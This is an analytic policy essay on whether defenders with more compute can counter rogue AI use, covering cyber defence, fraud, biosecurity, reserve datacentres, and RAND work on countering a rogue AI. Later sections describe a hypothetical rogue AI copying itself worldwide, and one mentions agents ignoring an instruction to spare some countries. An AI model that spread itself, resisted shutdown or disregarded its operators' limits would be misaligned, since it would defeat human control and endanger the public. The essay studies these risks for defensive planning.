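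The strength of Bostrom's argument depends on how likely it is that a technology will let anyone destroy a city with common materials. The argument would be hard to resist if such a technology existed, but today's released models do not seem to be one. The laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, and although newer models give better advice, users would still need a laboratory. The argument also shows that monitoring may be necessary without showing that it would work, and experience with file-sharing and illegal images suggests that it would miss many copies.

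### Milder alternatives

The main alternatives involve monitoring fewer people or companies. A few dozen developers publish the most capable open-weight models, while hundreds of millions of people own computers. Anthropic has proposed safety tests before release, and Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a ban on publishing models with expert virology skills. Both proposals focus on the smaller group, and neither requires anyone to search a home.

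Such rules come too late for models already public, and tests can miss abilities that later training brings out. The rules also need wide participation, because one developer that ignores them can release a model to the whole world. Still, getting the United States, China and a few other countries to test new models should be easier than getting every country to inspect its citizens' computers.

Controls on dangerous materials work regardless of which AI model, if any, advised the weapon maker. Someone who wants to build a virus from a published genetic sequence needs synthetic DNA, which most laboratories order from specialised companies. Many of these companies check the customer's identity and compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens, and a law could require all of them to do so. Machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA could weaken this control, and Bostrom names them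 as a technology that people should think twice about accelerating. However, a government could track sales of these machines far more easily than the copying of a file.

Hardening likely targets means making attacks on them less likely to succeed, for example by fixing security flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies use. Like controlling materials, this doesn't require knowing what is running on anyone's computer. But it takes time and money, and the owners of small systems are often slow to act.

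Governments could also watch for unusual purchases of hardware. Scher and colleagues propose that states make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent, so that inspectors could notice someone assembling a large cluster. This might reveal a group buying hundreds of graphics cards, though it would not reveal a person with one, and it would leave the contents of their computers private.

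Finally, the police can search a particular suspect's computer, in many countries with a judge's approval. The European Parliament wants to apply a similar principle to private messages. Ordering a dangerous DNA sequence or making a threat that a relative reports could justify such a search, and investigators could then read the suspect's conversations with a model. This approach would miss someone who needed no unusual materials, told nobody and aroused no suspicion, which is the kind of person Bostrom's panopticon is meant to catch.

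## Can defenders with more compute make up for what the controls miss?

Neither controls on datacentres nor searches of personal devices would stop all rogue use, so the case for tolerating released models depends on whether defenders can counter the rest. More compute helps them find software flaws and match large numbers of rogue agents. It helps much less with installing the fixes or testing a vaccine.

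### The case for outnumbering rogue users

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". According to TIME, he expected open models to cause less accidental harm because more people can examine and improve them. On deliberate misuse, he argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more compute "will be able to check bad actors with less compute".

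If rogue users had 0.1% of the world's chips, everyone else would have 999 times as many. If they had 5%, everyone else would have 19 times as many. But most legitimate chips are busy with other work. If their owners devoted 1% of them to defence, defenders would have about ten times as much compute as rogue users in the 0.1% case, but could have only about a fifth as much in the 5% case. Defenders can therefore count on having more compute only if datacentre controls are tight or owners will devote a lot of compute to defence when it matters.

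Companies may not do that on their own. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta plans to offer everyone free or affordable AI, with a "dynamic auction mechanism" to allocate compute among paying users. An auction favours whoever can pay most, so a hospital under attack could lose to an advertising company.

Zuckerberg's condition that everyone has similar models also takes an advantage away from large institutions. They can build or buy the best closed models, so they have both better AI and more of it until a comparable model is released, and then they only have more of it. The defenders who gain from a release are the smaller ones, who cannot build a model and may not get full access to a closed one.

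Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist, objected in TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". A government with most of a country's compute could use it against critics as easily as against criminals. Zuckerberg seems to share some of this worry. He told Axios in August 2026 that centralisation concerned him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss. Spreading compute among several rival institutions would reduce the danger of such misuse, but those institutions would then have to cooperate against rogue users.

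The AI industry made a different case in July 2026, while American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 77 signatory organisations when it appeared on 24 July, by PPC Land's count, and more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Zuckerberg expected large institutions to keep small bad actors in check, whereas the signatories want many more organisations to be able to defend themselves. They also ask governments to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute.

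Many signatories would profit from this. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents them out, so both do more business when customers run their own models. The signatories also include the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which have first-hand experience of defence.

On 27 July, 37 companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with a similar aim, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The same day, Anthropic published its chief executive Dario Amodei's reply to the letter. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but thought it "at least as likely" that broad access to AI would help attackers more than defenders.

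### Finding flaws and repairing them

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, concludes that AI has so far helped cyber defenders on balance. Security software can monitor a whole network continuously and respond as fast as an automated attack moves. Defenders can also pool what they learn about threats, which attackers working in secret often cannot do. Most of these tools cost almost nothing to run, so a company can put them on every machine.

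Withers thinks this advantage could disappear if the best AI needs a lot of inference. A defender would then have to pay to protect the whole network, while an attacker could spend everything on one part of it. Suppose defenders have *R* times as much compute as attackers and spread it evenly, while the attackers concentrate on a fraction *f* of the targets. At the places under attack,

*defenders' compute* / *attackers' compute* = *R* × *f*

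If attackers can concentrate their compute on one target while defenders must spread theirs evenly across a hundred, defenders with ten times as much compute overall would have only a tenth as much as the attackers at the target under attack. They would need a hundred times as much overall to match the attackers there.

The formula overstates the work of defending software that many organisations share. The makers of an operating system can search its code once and send the repair to every user, so their work does not grow with the number of targets. *The case for Nightingale Datacentres* (O'Malley, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic let the makers of critical software use Claude Mythos on their own code. The internet company Cloudflare found more than 2,000 bugs, including 400 critical security issues, and Mozilla found 271. An analysis of open-source projects found over 3,900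 serious vulnerabilities.

O'Malley warns that AI finds software flaws far faster than traditional methods can. Programmers then have to write and test a repair for each flaw, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it.

A campaign that began at the end of August shows what happens to organisations that are slow to fix publicly known flaws. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one person directed a few hundred AI agents at a program that schools and offices use to manage their printers. The agents exploited two flaws that had been public for four days. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and ignored an instruction to leave 28 countries alone.

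At the invented rate of 50 agents per eight-chip server, 300 agents need six servers. No plausible limit on datacentres would have stopped this campaign. More compute would not have helped the schools much either, because they needed someone to protect the print server within four days. Ezra and Zhang had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of open-weight models, since they were writing in the newsletter of Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that signed the industry letter.

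### Why defenders cannot automate as freely

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the reasons. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success when a break-in works, but defenders often have no such signal. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, whereas a mistaken repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon wrote that some company directors would see little difference between an outage caused by an attack and one caused by a mistaken repair. A person therefore has to weigh each risky action and take responsibility for it.

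Withers similarly expects unreliable AI to favour attackers, who can tolerate more failures and more damage to bystanders than defenders can. Extra compute might reduce mistakes and could let defenders test repairs on a copy of their network first, but it would not show how long a hospital can manage with its records offline.

Chismon advises starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as summarising reports of new threats. Organisations can judge other tasks by, for example, how many systems an action would affect and whether they could undo it. Chismon considers making autonomous defence safe enough for wide use an unsolved problem, and tells organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way meanwhile. The NCSC is nevertheless building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.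 In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, UK AISI and the NCSC also expect AI to help defenders harden their systems and detect threats.

Defenders were not clearly losing when Chismon wrote. Software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, and Martin reports that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The printer campaign is one serious exception. It used published flaws, and every published fix can show attackers what to look for on machines that haven't installed it. A record number of fixes may therefore protect organisations that install them promptly while making the rest easier to attack.

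Withers also worries about AI that can carry out an entire attack. The most sophisticated cyberattacks take months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, which may be one reason they played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Agents that prepared such attacks quickly would leave defenders and diplomats little time to react. But Withers says he gives these dangers more space than the defenders' advantages because they would be so destabilising, not necessarily because the evidence for them is stronger.

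### What Hugging Face needed

Hugging Face needed very little compute to investigate its July breach. When closed models refused to help, it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that runs on a single eight-chip server. At $2 per chip-hour, the server costs $16 an hour. A thousand times as much compute would hardly have helped the investigators, which fits Kassianik and colleagues' finding that more compute barely helps with such work.

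Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the attack records inside the company.

In an opinion article for the think tank CEPA, the consultant Brian Williamson takes the case as evidence that AI defence matches AI offence as long as safety restrictions don't get in the way. He wants governments to embrace open models because determined attackers will get capable AI whatever the rules are. The case is good evidence that restrictions can hinder defenders at a bad moment, but it is weaker support for open models, since providers of closed models could solve the same problem by giving verified investigators a less restricted version. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

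Williamson also cites the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, who thinks AI is ultimately likely to help defenders more than attackers. Several bad years could still come first. O'Malley expects an awkward period while AI finds the flaws in half a century of human-written code. In the long run, defenders could remove most of the old flaws and use AI to write safer software, and extra compute would speed up both. Organisations that cannot replace their old systems would benefit last.

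### Fraud

According to Withers, experts generally agree that by 2025 AI had helped attackers most in tricking people, for example with fake emails that no longer contain telltale mistakes. Defenders should have plenty of compute to counter this. A large email company can afford to have a small model read every incoming message, since processing a few hundred words costs very little.

However, the company has to be able to see the message, and it cannot read an encrypted chat or listen to a private phone call without the kind of scanning that Europeans have argued about for years. A victim who trusts the fraudster may also ignore a warning. Banks can still delay a suspicious payment, but they need clear rules on who bears the loss more than they need more compute to do this.

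### Biology

Amodei's main example of an imbalance between attack and defence is an engineered pandemic. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He says defence would take several years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

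The history of those vaccines supports his point about defence. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators first authorised it that December, and most of the world's population waited longer. The company spent most of the year testing the vaccine on people and preparing to manufacture it. If AI had reduced the design time to an hour, the vaccine would have arrived only a few days sooner.

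More compute could shorten some of the other steps. Better predictions might let researchers drop bad vaccine candidates before a trial, and AI could help engineers plan a factory. But ten times as much compute would not make trials, production or vaccination ten times faster, because a trial still has to last long enough for some participants to encounter the disease, and somebody has to fill the vials and give the injections.

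Amodei's claim about attack is less certain, given the results of the laboratory trial with novices. He writes only that sufficiently capable models "may" make such an attack possible, and he wants tests before release to settle the question. These tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how fast a country could vaccinate its population. The case for holding back a dangerous model therefore also depends on an honest estimate of how long defence takes.

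Defenders can do some of the slow work in advance by stockpiling protective equipment, improving ventilation, monitoring sewage for new viruses and keeping vaccine factories ready. Few of these measures need a large datacentre. A government that cut spending on them because it expected its compute to protect it from a pandemic would be less safe.

### The law, and the number of targets

Some people doubt that a compute advantage would be decisive even against rogue agents. A defender's AI has to obey the law, so it needs permission to enter someone else's machine, even to remove a hostile program, whereas a rogue agent can spread to any computer it can hack and use stolen money to pay for help. Defenders also have to protect every kind of target, since excellent cyber defence does not prevent a catastrophe if attackers can cause one through biology alone.

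Having to obey the law handicaps defenders less than it might seem to, because they can hire staff openly, and police and compute providers will cooperate with them. A provider can stop a rogue agent by closing an account, so defenders don't need an AI system that can beat it. Governments can also extend defenders' powers. In 2021 an American court allowed the FBI to remove malicious software from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners first. Courts could approve similar operations against rogue agents, though probably not as fast as the agents work, and operations on foreign machines would need foreign approval.

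The usual answer to the second objection is to use several layers of defence, since an attack often has to get past all of them. If each of four independent layers stops half of all attacks, about 6% get through. How well this protects defenders depends on how often attackers can try. After fifty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%. A limit on rogue compute helps when attempts use a lot of compute, by reducing how many they can make, but it adds little when an attempt costs $10.

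Zuckerberg's argument is most convincing when large numbers of agents compete and each side's strength depends on how many copies it can run. Companies could run hundreds of times as many agents as the 62,500 that rogue users could run in the stricter of the earlier examples. They would also have better models and the cooperation of the people who own the machines, but they would still have to find the rogue agents.

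### Emergency options against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do if defenders failed and a rogue AI spread around the world. It assumes the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat, and considers three measures that one country might conceivably take alone and at short notice.

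The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, and nobody can predict how many would survive. The pulse might also wreck the power grids that people depend on, and other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that it may not be viable at all.

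Shutting down the internet could make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. But the internet has few central points of failure, so many companies in many countries would have to act together, and a capable AI might find routes that remained open. A shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety and industrial control systems. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from the world's computers without the internet to coordinate the work.

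The option closest to Zuckerberg's idea is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. Some programs would occupy the computing power it needs, while others would search for its copies and delete them. If this worked, it would do less damage than the other two options. But Vermeer considers it speculative, doubts that it would defeat a sophisticated opponent, and warns that the programs could also escape control.

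Vermeer finds none of the three reliable. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and putting most of the effort into prevention. In an interview with Vox, he complained that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". His paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a datacentre, which he thinks would probably be better when the authorities know where the AI is running. This is a reason to control datacentres even if the controls miss some computers. A register of chips and good records of who rents them would help the authorities find more of the AI's copies and switch them off without harming everyone else, though they wouldn't help with copies on private machines.

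RAND has also rehearsed the political side of such a crisis in four runs of an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played the American president's senior security advisers after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that nobody controlled, so they needed to know quickly who was responsible. Many thought present capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

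The participants' priorities were faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher critical infrastructure, and a detailed plan made in advance. Compute could speed up the analysis, as it did for Hugging Face, but people would still have to decide who has the authority to shut down a datacentre and persuade Beijing that an attack from American servers was an accident. The exercise shows where experienced people expect to get stuck, but it doesn't establish how a real crisis would go.

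### Reserve datacentres

O'Malley proposes that Britain have "Nightingale" datacentres, a name that recalls the emergency hospitals it built in 2020. He credits UK AISI with expert testing of new models but doubts that testing is enough to protect the country from an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

A reserve of chips would be useful if many organisations needed to search their software or investigate break-ins at once. It would also give the government compute that a foreign company could not withdraw. But the government would need a model to run on it, and the American order to Anthropic in June showed how suddenly British users can lose access to a foreign one. The reserve would therefore need either an agreement that survived such orders or a good open-weight model.

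Keeping chips idle is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 16,000 chips idle would mean losing about $280 million a year in rent, and the chips would soon be out of date. The government could instead let researchers use them in normal times, or pay commercial datacentres for the right to take over some of their chips in an emergency. Either arrangement would also need people ready to act on the results. The Nightingale hospitals treated few patients, partly because they had too few trained staff for their beds.
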